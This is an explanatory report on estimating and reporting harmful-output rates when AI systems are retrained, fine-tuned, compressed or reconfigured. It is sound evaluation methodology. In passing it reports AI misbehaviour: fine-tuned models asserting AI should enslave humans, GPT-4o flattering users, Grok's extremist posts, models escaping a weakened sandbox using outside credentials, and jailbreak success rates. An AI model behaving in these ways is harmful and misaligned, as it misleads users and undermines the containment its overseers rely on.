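Suppose the logarithm of a run's failure rate follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The tested run has its own random departure from $\mu$, and so does the next run. The test adds sampling error, whose variance on the log scale is about $1/k$ when the testers found $k$ failures. The difference between the next run's true log rate and the observed log rate therefore has variance

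$$\tau^2+\tau^2+\frac{1}{k}=2\tau^2+\frac{1}{k},$$

and the 95 percent prediction interval runs from the observed rate divided by a factor $F$ to the observed rate multiplied by $F$, where

$$F=\exp\left(1.96\sqrt{2\tau^2+\frac{1}{k}}\right).$$

The variance $\tau^2$ appears twice because the tested run, like the next one, may be unusually good or bad. To estimate the recipe's typical rate instead of the next run's, one would count it only once.

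If $\tau=0.4$, for example, about two-thirds of runs would have failure rates within a factor of 1.5 of the typical rate. With 6 failures, the variance is $0.32+0.167=0.487$ and $F$ is about 3.9, so the interval for the next run is about 0.08 to 1.2 percent. Setting $\tau$ to zero gives about 0.13 to 0.67 percent for the tested version, which is close to the exact interval.

To see how much the choice of $\tau$ matters, one can convert the rerun experiments to the same scale. Dividing a standard deviation by $p(1-p)$ gives the approximate variation in the log odds, which for rare failures is nearly the same as the log rate. The 3.44 points in the jailbreak experiment become about 0.14. The admission rates in the 20 puzzle-solving runs had a standard deviation of 0.189 around an average of 0.628, which becomes about 0.8. The table shows the interval for the next run in each case:

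| Variation between runs, $\tau$ | After 6 failures in 2,000 (%) | After 60 failures in 20,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the tested version itself) | 0.13 to 0.67 | 0.23 to 0.39 |
| 0.14 | 0.12 to 0.73 | 0.19 to 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 to 1.2 | 0.10 to 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 to 3.2 | 0.03 to 2.8 |

The ordinary interval is nearly wide enough for a retrained model if runs vary as little as in the jailbreak experiment. If they vary as much as in the puzzle experiment, the hospital learns very little about the next version, and testing ten times as many prompts hardly helps. Both experiments measured behavior far more common than 1 response in 300, so the converted values are only a rough guide.

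### Why one run cannot reveal the variation

The 6 failures are equally compatible with every value of $\tau$. They could come from a perfectly repeatable recipe with a failure rate of 0.30 percent, or from a recipe with a typical rate of 0.67 percent and a $\tau$ of 0.8 that happened to produce a fairly good model. All 2,000 responses came from the same run, so any effect of chance in that run applies to all of them and would also apply to 2,000 more.

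Even several training runs give only a rough estimate of $\tau$. Suppose a developer trains five models and tests each enough to make sampling error negligible. If the standard deviation of the five log rates is 0.4, the 95 percent interval for $\tau$ is about 0.24 to 1.15. With 20 models and the same standard deviation, it would be about 0.30 to 0.58. A developer who estimates $\tau$ from five runs has to replace the 1.96 in the formula with a larger number, about 2.8, to allow for the uncertainty in the estimate.

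The task is even harder with only 2,000 prompts per model. Each model would have about 6 failures, so sampling error alone would give the log rates a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. The developer would have to subtract this sampling variation from the total, and with five models the remainder could easily come out as zero or twice its true value.

### Recipes with occasional bad runs

The bell curve can fit the results very poorly if most runs succeed and a few collapse. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, tested 36 recipes for hallucination detectors. They ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs, and counted a run as failed if its detector scored below 0.70, where guessing scores 0.50.

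One recipe, based on the older model RoBERTa-large, had an average score of 0.88, but almost none of its models scored near that. Most scored about 0.97, while 12 of the 59 fell below the required 0.70, several of them close to guessing. A hospital that retrained such a detector could end up with one that flags nothing, and staff might take the lack of flags to mean that nothing is wrong.

A smaller experiment with larger models shows a similar pattern. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and repeated one training recipe with three random seeds. Two of the models scored about 76 percent on their benchmark and the third scored 68.7 percent. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that the variation from training was about twice the sampling error. Three runs are too few to show whether the low score belongs to a separate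 group of bad runs. The benchmark also measured accuracy rather than harm.

When runs can collapse, it makes more sense to ask how often a run misses a required standard. Choi and colleagues treat each training run as one trial and apply the same exact binomial method that applies to prompts. To show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 5 percent of runs fail, a developer needs 59 runs without a failure. To show with 99 percent confidence that no more than 1 percent fail, the developer needs 459 runs without a failure. After five runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 37 percent, even at 90 percent confidence.

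Few developers publish results from more than one training run. Choi and colleagues read 296 model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Only three included such results, and none included information on how often runs fail.

Developers can make a training recipe more consistent. Choi and colleagues compared two recipes for the model Mistral-7B and found that 2 percent of runs failed with the one that trained longer in smaller steps, compared with 21 percent with the other. Feng and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model close to its starting behavior on puzzles it had failed. This reduced the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.19 to 0.09 in their small model, but the model solved fewer puzzles.

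### Fine-tuning on new data

The prediction interval applies only if the next run uses the same recipe. Most updates are meant to change something, so they can shift the typical failure rate as well as add random variation. Choi and colleagues found a large shift when they reused a training procedure on different data. With BERT-base, none of 59 runs failed on the original question-answering task, but 20 of 29 failed when they trained and tested the model on dialogue.

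Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers substantially raised the harmfulness score for both open models and both data sets. When the researchers instead trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, the score rose much less, which suggests that unfamiliar content, rather than the process of fine-tuning itself, caused most of the damage.

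Fraser and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, whose harmfulness score fell after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. They suspect that OpenAI had added protections to the service, but outsiders could not see what OpenAI had done. A customer therefore can't assume that a change will have the same effect on a hosted model as on an open one.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. On a set of unrelated questions, the original model gave no misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned model gave them about 20 percent of the time. In some answers, it asserted that AI should enslave humans. The newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave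 misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it.

The fine-tuned models usually still refused explicit harmful requests, so a test containing only those requests could give nearly the same failure rate before and after the update, even though the model had become much worse in ordinary conversation.

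Later work suggests that the size of this effect is hard to predict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open models and 13 fine-tuning data sets, and reports that susceptibility varied widely with no clear relation to model size. The paper acknowledges that its intervals leave out the variation between training runs, because each combination of model and data set had only one seed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the effect was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and at first a few good examples were enough to reverse it. A developer who knows about the problem may therefore be able to reverse it, but two data sets that look alike to the developer could produce very different failure rates.

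### Several changes in one release

Testing each change separately may not show a developer how the changes will behave together. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

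OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company did not test for sycophancy when approving releases. A narrower interval on the existing tests would not have helped, because none of them measured the rate that had changed.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and finished the next day. It edited the new model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version on April 28, which took about a day. Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old model, the new model, and the new model with different instructions.

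### Compression

Suppliers also compress models to make them cheaper to run, usually by storing each weight with fewer bits. This involves no further training, but it changes the weights, so the model can give different answers. Fraser and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Kumar and colleagues suggesting that models compressed to 2 bits per weight were more vulnerable than those with 4 or 8. Those results concern older models and one severe level of compression, so they justify little more than asking whether the tested and deployed versions were compressed in the same way.

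### Changes that leave the weights alone

A deployed system can change suddenly without any change to the model. On July 7, 2025, an update to the software around Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, reintroduced old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. Grok then produced extremist posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. In a statement quoted by Wccftech, xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. If so, a test of the model alone would have given the same failure rate before, during and after the incident.

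Changes to instructions and settings can also cause smaller problems that take longer to find. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made its coding tool worse:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on April 10.
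- On April 16, it added an instruction limiting the length of the model's messages. It removed this on April 20.

Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks without finding a problem. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3 percent drop for two models. None of the three changes affected the company's API, so outside testers using it would have seen nothing wrong. These were failures of quality rather than safety, but an edited instruction or lost context could change a harmful-output rate in the same way.

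Faults in serving software may affect only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September of that year. One bug at first sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic then raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally made the system select tokens that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai characters in an English answer. A third could remove the most likely token from consideration.

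The effect of such a fault on the overall failure rate depends on the share of requests it reaches. Suppose the system in the running example normally fails 0.30 percent of the time, but fails 5 percent of the time on faulty servers. If 0.8 percent of requests reach those servers, the overall rate rises only to about 0.34 percent. In a test of 2,000 prompts, about 16 would go to the faulty servers and produce fewer than one failure on average, so the test would almost certainly miss the problem. If 16 percent of requests were affected, the overall rate would be about 1.05 percent, well above the original interval.

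Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also affected users unevenly, because once the system had sent a request to the wrong kind of server, it tended to send that user's follow-up messages there too. An average failure rate of 0.34 percent could therefore include a few people whose rate was close to 5 percent for a whole conversation.

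## Using earlier test results after an update

The testers ran version A, and the hospital has an interval of 0.11 to 0.65 percent for its failure rate. The supplier now replaces A with a new version, B. The hospital has to work out what changed, how confident it can be that B fails no more often than A, what conclusions that confidence supports on its own, and how much new testing it needs.

### The identical-system rule

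Safety engineers in other industries use a standard, IEC 61508, that accepts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*). Under that rule, the hospital would have to discard its result even if the supplier had only corrected a spelling mistake in the system's instructions.

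Salako and colleagues think one could reasonably call this rule "too Draconian". The old test is no longer a sample of the behavior that the hospital wants to predict, and a small change can drastically reduce reliability. But this is rare, so the old result is still relevant. It is hard to work out how much less relevant it has become.

Some regulators are more flexible. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. Both rules depend on a judgment that the new system is no worse, but neither specifies how much weight to give that judgment when it is uncertain.

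### Starting from beliefs one can defend

Combining the old test with beliefs about the update in a Bayesian analysis normally requires a joint prior, which gives a probability to every possible pair of failure rates for A and B. Few people could justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 percent sure that B is no worse than A". The assessor then uses the test results to update every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the least favorable answer.

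The result is cautious only for the claim it was calculated for. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the worst prior for one claim may not be the worst for another. The method also assumes the statistical model is correct, and even a small departure from independent trials can change the results substantially.

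### The "no worse" bound

Suppose the hospital knows that A's failure rate is exactly $p$ and has confidence $c$ that B's rate, $p_B$, is no higher. The expected failure rate of B is then

$$E[p_B]=c\,E[p_B\mid p_B\le p]+(1-c)\,E[p_B\mid p_B>p].$$

The first average on the right can't exceed $p$. The hospital has said nothing about how bad B might be if it is worse, so the second average could be as high as 1, meaning that every response is harmful. This gives the bound that Littlewood and colleagues derived:

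$$E[p_B]\le c\,p+(1-c)=1-(1-p)\,c.$$

With $p=0.3$ percent and $c=99$ percent, B's expected failure rate could be as high as 1.3 percent, more than four times A's. Most of that comes from a 1 percent chance that B fails on every prompt. Nobody expects a supplier to release such a system, but the hospital has to state that belief as an assumption before using it in the calculation. If the hospital can justify assuming that B fails on at most 5 percent of prompts, the bound drops to about 0.35 percent.

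Uncertainty about A raises the bound. Under a uniform prior, the original test leaves a 2.5 percent chance that A's rate is above 0.65 percent. With the 1 percent doubt about the update, the hospital's probability that both beliefs hold could be as low as 96.5 percent. The bound becomes $1-0.965\times(1-0.0065)$, or about 4.1 percent.

A few clean tests of B help a great deal. Applying the formulas from Littlewood and colleagues to the running example, with A's rate fixed at 0.3 percent, gives these upper limits on B's expected failure rate:

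| Confidence that B is no worse | No tests of B (%) | 10 prompts, no failures (%) | 100 prompts, no failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 1.3 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Ten clean prompts are enough to make it very unlikely that B nearly always fails. But no number of clean tests can bring the bound below 0.30 percent, because "no worse" allows B to be as bad as A. To reduce the bound further, the hospital would need to state some belief that A's own rate might be below 0.3 percent.

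The table assumes that B passes every test. If B's true failure rate is 0.3 percent, it has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 prompts. Salako and Muhammad extend the method to tests with some failures. Their extension applies when the assessor can say how likely the failure rate is to fall in each of several ranges.

### How confident one can be that an update is no worse

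Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had put a number on this confidence. They suggest that when programmers fix a known fault, 50 percent is a cautious choice, since a fix is more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. Adding an independent safety check to an otherwise unchanged system justifies much more confidence, but not certainty, because the check could create new problems.

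The record so far does not support near 99 percent confidence that a new generation of an AI model is no worse than the last. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of violations fell in five of the newer models and rose in four. Some of those changes may be due to chance, but a hospital that relied only on this record would be about 56 percent confident that B was no worse. That gives a bound of 45 percent, so the hospital would learn almost nothing about B without testing it.

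### Why A's record is too optimistic a prior for B

Someone who is certain that B is no worse than A could use everything they believe about A's failure rate as the prior for B, then update it on B's tests. Littlewood and colleagues show that this shortcut is optimistic, although it seems cautious because it gives B no credit for being better.

The shortcut is cautious until B is first tested, because the worst case is then that B has exactly the same failure rate as A. After B passes its tests, the shortcut is not necessarily cautious, because it ignores the possibility that B's improvement depends on A's failure rate. If A's rate is high, B may have improved just enough to pass the tests while still failing at a rate that matters. If A's rate is already low, B may not have improved at all. This uneven improvement is possible even when B is certain to be no worse than A.

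In one of their examples, the prior for A is Beta(0.9, 900), with an average failure rate of about 0.1 percent. The table compares the shortcut with the worst case for someone who is certain that B is no worse:

| Clean tests of B | Expected failures per million, using A's distribution as the prior | Expected failures per million, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 |
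| 10,000 | 83 | 138 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 |

The difference is small after 1,000 tests, but after 100,000 the worst case is about three times as high. The shortcut is therefore most misleading when someone uses a long run of tests without failures to claim a very low failure rate.

### What old evidence is worth in new tests

An expected failure rate is an average over the assessor's beliefs about the rate, so it doesn't show how likely B's failure rate is to exceed a given limit. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate the worst-case confidence that the rate is below the limit. They use this to estimate how many new tests the old evidence can replace.

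Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer traffic scenarios, and begins with two beliefs:

- In each season, there is an 80 percent chance that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- There is a 90 percent chance that summer is no worse than winter. Difficult conditions make up 9 percent of summer scenarios and 14 percent of winter ones, which supports this belief.

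After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the worst-case confidence in the claim is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9 percent. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add little because the assessor's starting beliefs limit how far confidence can rise.

The ratio of about eight to one comes from the chosen beliefs and an invented driving record. The car also stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The hospital could do a similar calculation for B, but it would need its own beliefs and could not assume that eight old prompts are worth one new one.

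A very long record for A can even worsen the worst case for B. Salako and colleagues consider a car that moves to a new city, where its maker wants to claim less than one fatal event per 100 million miles. With the beliefs they tried, fatality-free miles in the old city increased confidence in this claim until they reached roughly 500 million, after which more miles reduced it.

This happens because, under the stated beliefs, the car could be almost perfect in the old city and just over the limit in the new one. Every clean mile in the old city makes it more likely that the car is almost perfect there, so it also gives this bad combination more weight. A sensible assessor would keep the extra miles, look for evidence that a car with such a good record is unlikely to do badly in the new city, and add that belief to the calculation.

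### Running both versions on the same prompts

The direct way to learn about B is to test it. Suppose the hospital runs B on the same 2,000 prompts and the same judge finds 10 harmful responses, 3 of them to prompts on which A also failed:

| | B safe | B harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A safe | 1,987 | 7 |
| A harmful | 3 | 3 |

B's own exact 95 percent interval is about 0.24 to 0.92 percent and doesn't depend on any beliefs about A. Whether B is worse than A is a separate question, which Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) address in *When LLMs get significantly worse* with a version of McNemar's 1947 test. They designed their version to check whether a change that makes a model cheaper to run also makes it less accurate.

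The test uses only the 10 prompts on which the versions disagree. If A and B have the same overall failure rate, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Here they split 7 to 3 against B. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

$$2\times\frac{\binom{10}{7}+\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}}=\frac{352}{1024}\approx0.34.$$

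If the two versions were equally likely to fail, a result like this would occur about a third of the time, so the test does not show that B is worse. Kübler and colleagues recommend counting only splits against the new version, which gives a probability of 0.17 and leads to the same conclusion.

The test does not show that the versions are equal either. A 95 percent interval for the difference in failure rates, calculated with a method for paired results, runs from B failing about 0.13 percentage points less often than A to 0.59 points more often. B could be slightly safer than A, or about three times as likely to fail.

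Treating "no significant difference" as approval can therefore be dangerous. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulates an updated model that is slightly worse than the allowed tolerance in one of 32 categories, with 512 observations in each. A rule that blocked the update only when a test detected harm released it 99.7 percent of the time. A non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the new version is within the tolerance, released it 2.6 percent of the time. However, the non-inferiority test also becomes less likely to release a safe update as the number of categories grows.

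The hospital has to choose the tolerance before it sees the results. *SafeStart* (2026), which examines a way of making models cheaper to run, uses a tolerance of 3 percentage points. That may be reasonable in a test where harmful answers are common. For a system that fails 0.3 percent of the time, it would allow the failure rate to rise to 3.3 percent, and B would pass easily. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, the hospital would need about 31,000 prompts for an 80 percent chance of approving a version whose true failure rate was the same as A's, if the versions disagreed as often as they do here.

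### How many prompts a comparison needs

Comparing two versions takes far more prompts than showing that one version's failure rate is below a limit. Kaur considers two versions tested on separate prompts, one failing 1 percent of the time and the other 0.5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each version, or 4,670 if they also want to detect a change for the worse. For a single version, 299 prompts with no failures are enough to put a 95 percent upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate.

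For the running example's failure rate of 0.3 percent, the same calculation gives about 12,300 prompts per version to detect a drop to 0.15 percent and about 6,200 to detect a rise to 0.6 percent, so the original 2,000 prompts were unlikely to reveal a doubling.

Using the same prompts for both versions reduces these numbers if the versions tend to fail on the same ones. Let $f$ be the share of prompts on which they disagree and $\delta$ the difference between their failure rates. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in one direction, the number of prompts needed is roughly

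$$N\approx\frac{6.2\,f}{\delta^2}.$$

If B fails twice as often as A, about 2,100 prompts are enough when B fails on every prompt that A does, and about 4,100 when it repeats half of A's failures. If it repeats none of them, pairing gives no advantage.

Pairing is more useful for ordinary accuracy tests. Kübler and colleagues describe a typical case in which both versions answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on 10 percent of them. Ignoring the pairing would more than double the standard error of the difference in that case, but would raise it only from 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points in the running example.

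The same model can fail on different prompts each time it runs, so some disagreements would occur even without the update. Running A a second time shows how many to expect.

The same judge also has to score both systems. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines five updates to models that grade essays, and all five changed how severely the model graded. If the hospital's judge has been updated since the first test, the hospital should have the new judge score A's saved responses as well as B's. Otherwise, B could look less safe than A only because the new judge is stricter.

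### Full retest, partial retest or monitoring

How much to retest depends on which responses the change could affect. The hospital can use the five features in Reynolds's audit to check which parts of its evidence still apply. The following is a reasonable starting point, though not an established standard:

| Change | What it could affect | What to do before release |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning and compression | Any response | Full retest |
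| New general instructions or default settings | Any response | Full retest |
| New tool, or a new group of users | Mainly the new use | Test the new use, plus a random sample of the old prompts |
| Additional filter on finished responses | Which responses reach users | Run the filter on saved responses and test what happens after a block |
| Serving software or hardware that should leave answers unchanged | Ideally nothing | Run a paired check, then monitor each group of servers |
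| Billing or page layout | Probably nothing | Rely on monitoring |

A partial retest can mislead if testers choose its prompts based on old failures. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) describes a way to update records of how well models write code by running each new version only on the problems the old version got wrong. This reduces the output by 77 to 89 percent, and a full test once a year checks for new errors.

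Rerunning only the 6 prompts on which A failed could badly mislead the hospital about B's safety. The hospital would find the 3 failures that B shares with A but miss B's 7 new ones. B would appear to fail on 0.15 percent of the 2,000 prompts, half of A's observed rate, when it actually failed on 0.50 percent.

Predicting where new failures will appear is also difficult. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compares several warning signs across six benchmarks. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while differences between the two versions' probabilities were better predictors for harder mathematics and code. Because no one signal works best for every task, a partial retest should include some prompts chosen at random.

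Monitoring alone is suitable only when a change is unlikely to affect the answers or when a failure does little harm. Suppose B's failure rate has doubled to 0.6 percent. If a service's judge checks 10,000 responses a day, it would find about 60 failures instead of 30, and the operator would probably notice within a day. But if the service gives a million responses a day, about 6,000 harmful ones would already have reached users. The operator of a small service with 200 responses a day would need about two weeks to have a good chance of noticing.

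Monitoring is still necessary after a full retest because some faults, like the Claude routing bug, affect too few requests for a test to find. A sudden rise in failures, a change in the system's behavior or a new kind of user should prompt another test, even if the supplier has not reported an update.

### Old prompts and new ones

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing every update on two sets of prompts, a permanent set and a fresh one. The permanent set allows direct comparison between versions. The fresh set shows how the new version handles requests that nobody has used to test or improve it.

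For the permanent set, Abbas and colleagues suggest measuring the share of requests on which the two versions choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Staff can then look at the requests where the outcome changed, though a change is not necessarily bad. The measure misses cases where both versions answer and only the new answer is dangerous, so they would use it alongside ordinary scoring.

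Even when the overall score barely moves, many individual answers can change. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) examines two updates to small Llama and Qwen models. In these updates, 21 and 28 percent of the benchmark questions showed a reliable change, some for better and some for worse. Testing each question once missed 42 percent of these changes. The paper recommends collecting at least three responses per question when comparing versions.

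Old prompts lose value once the developer has trained on them, so the hospital should keep its permanent set private and replace part of it after each test.

Attack prompts become outdated particularly quickly. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports an automated search for attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. Only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of the attacks that worked on one generation also worked on another. When the search started afresh on each model, its success rate was 19.0 percent for Gemma 2, 33.7 percent for Gemma 3 and 12.3 percent for Gemma 4. Someone who tested Gemma 3 only with attacks found on Gemma 2 could have thought it much safer than Gemma 2, when it was probably easier to attack.

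### Certified limits on updates

It would be more convenient to know in advance that an update can't do much damage. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, try to provide this by restricting how far each of a model's weights can move. Their method has three main steps:

1. Choose a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an existing task, and collect a sample of examples of that task.
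2. Find a range for each weight such that the model still meets the requirement on the sample for every combination of weights within those ranges. The method calculates the worst output that any combination could produce, and makes the ranges as large as it can.
3. Train the model on new data in any way, and move any weight that ends up outside its range back to the nearest limit.

The guarantee then holds whatever the new data contain, even if someone chose them to cause harm. It covers only the stated requirement, on inputs like those in the sample, so the model may still learn the new task poorly.

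The sample also limits the strength of the guarantee. To extend it from $N$ examples to the population they came from with 95 percent confidence, one of the paper's formulas adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2N)}$ to the error rate. With 2,000 prompts, the margin is 2.7 percentage points. Even if no permitted update could cause a new failure on those prompts, the formula would guarantee only that the failure rate is at most about 3.0 percent, ten times the observed rate. The exact method gives much tighter limits for rare failures, but the hospital would still need a new sample if the mix of requests changed.

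The method is also far from ready for large language models. Its worst-case calculations become less precise as a network gets deeper, which can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on small image classifiers and on text classifiers for hate speech and product reviews. In one experiment, they adapted only the last layer of an image model. A chatbot's harmful answers are much harder to express as a requirement the calculation can use, because deciding whether an answer is harmful normally takes a judge. A limit on the weights also doesn't protect against changes the supplier makes to the instructions, filters or serving software.

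## Stating the uncertainty in an evaluation report

The hospital can check and adjust its interval because it knows how the testers drew their 2,000 prompts, how many responses they collected and how many of those failed. Readers of published evaluations often know less.

### What AI companies disclose

Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models. Only one result in them gave the exact numbers of failures and trials behind a rate of harmful outputs. None of the disclosures described how far the trials depended on one another, so readers could not estimate an effective sample size. Kaur calls the review preliminary and is developing the full audit separately.

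More recent results vary a good deal. The table below uses Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card and launch page, and Help Net Security's news report on a newer Anthropic model, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Result | Number of trials | Uncertainty shown | One trial |
|---|---|---|---|
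| Claude Fable 5.1, harmful requests (system card) | Not given beside the result | A ± figure, not defined beside the result | One prompt |
| Claude Fable 5.1, an outside company's automated attacks (system card) | 200 | None | One query |
| GPT-6 Astra, known jailbreaks (system card) | A fixed set, size not given in the description | 95% confidence interval | One attack prompt |
| GPT-6 Astra, going beyond an authorized target (launch page) | Not given beside the result | None | One case |
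| Claude Mythos 5.2, reaching outside a sandbox (news report) | More than 1,800 | None | One scenario |

Both system cards specify which version the testers ran. Anthropic used the final snapshot of its model without the extra safeguards it applies in production. It tested the model both on its own through the API and with a near-final version of the instructions it uses on claude.ai.

Through the API, 94.67 percent of responses to harmful requests were harmless, with a margin of ±0.73 points. On claude.ai, the figures were 99.53 percent and ±0.08 points. The uncertainty is harder to interpret because Anthropic does not give the number of prompts or explain the ±, either in the table or in the text around it. It refers readers to an earlier card for most of its methods.

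Under the normal approximation, a reader can try to estimate the effective number of independent responses from the standard error SE as about $\hat p(1-\hat p)/\text{SE}^2$. If the ± is one standard error, the API result is equivalent to about 950 independent responses and the claude.ai result to about 7,300. If the ± is a 95 percent margin, the numbers are about 3,600 and 28,000. Either way, the claude.ai result seems to contain nearly eight times as much information, although the card describes the same test in both settings.

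The claude.ai test may have used more prompts, or Anthropic may have widened the API margin because failures occurred in clusters. Clustering is plausible, since most of the model's decline compared with Claude Opus 5 came from requests about illegal substances. Readers can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right.

Some of the margins also include impossible scores. In the child safety tests, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90 percent ±0.15 points, a range that extends above 100 percent. Perfect scores have no margin. Both problems are typical of the normal approximation when failures are rare.

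The missing margins matter most in small tests. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the older Claude Fable 5 responded appropriately 58 percent of the time through the API, with a margin of ±14 points. This implies about 48 independent conversations if the margin is a 95 percent margin, and about 12 if it is one standard error. On claude.ai the same model scored 100 percent. If that test was the same size, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 6 percent with 48 conversations and 22 percent with 12.

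Confusion between the two kinds of margin is probably common. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, looked at recent charts from AI companies. When the charts had error bars, the bars almost always showed one standard error on either side of the estimate, often without a clear label. Such a bar contains the true value in only about 68 percent of samples, so a reader who mistakes it for a 95 percent interval will think the result is about twice as precise as it is.

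Arawjo quotes an Anthropic label that describes error bars from "bootstrap sampling within problems". The label is too short to make clear whether Anthropic resampled the answers to each problem while keeping the problems fixed. If so, the error bars leave out the chance variation from choosing the problems.

Other results are easier to use. For its new test of influence operations, such as networks of fake online personas, Anthropic reports generating 10 conversations from each of 16 scenarios, so readers know that the 160 conversations are not independent. The card also reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried to get useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries. It succeeded on 2 of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. If the queries were independent, the exact 95 percent interval for the dual-use queries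 is about 0.24 to 7.0 percent, and the upper bound for the harmful ones is about 3 percent.

Even an approximate count of scenarios lets readers estimate the interval. Help Net Security describes a test in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 21 percent for Mythos 5.1. With 1,800 independent scenarios, 3.1 percent is about 56 failures, and the exact interval is about 2.4 to 4.0 percent. The difference from Opus 5.5 is only about 4 scenarios and could easily be chance, but the improvement on Mythos 5.1 is large enough that it is very unlikely to be chance.

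OpenAI's card also has a dated change log. On September 22, 2026, for example, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark because the earlier tests had been set up wrongly. Someone who had copied the original figures could see from the log that they needed replacing.

### Requirements and advice

Most guidance on reporting uncertainty is voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the EU's code of practice gives those developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic's compliance framework lists the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the regimes it covers. A duty to evaluate a model is narrower than a duty to publish every result with its count and interval, so a company that meets the first duty may not have published its results this way.

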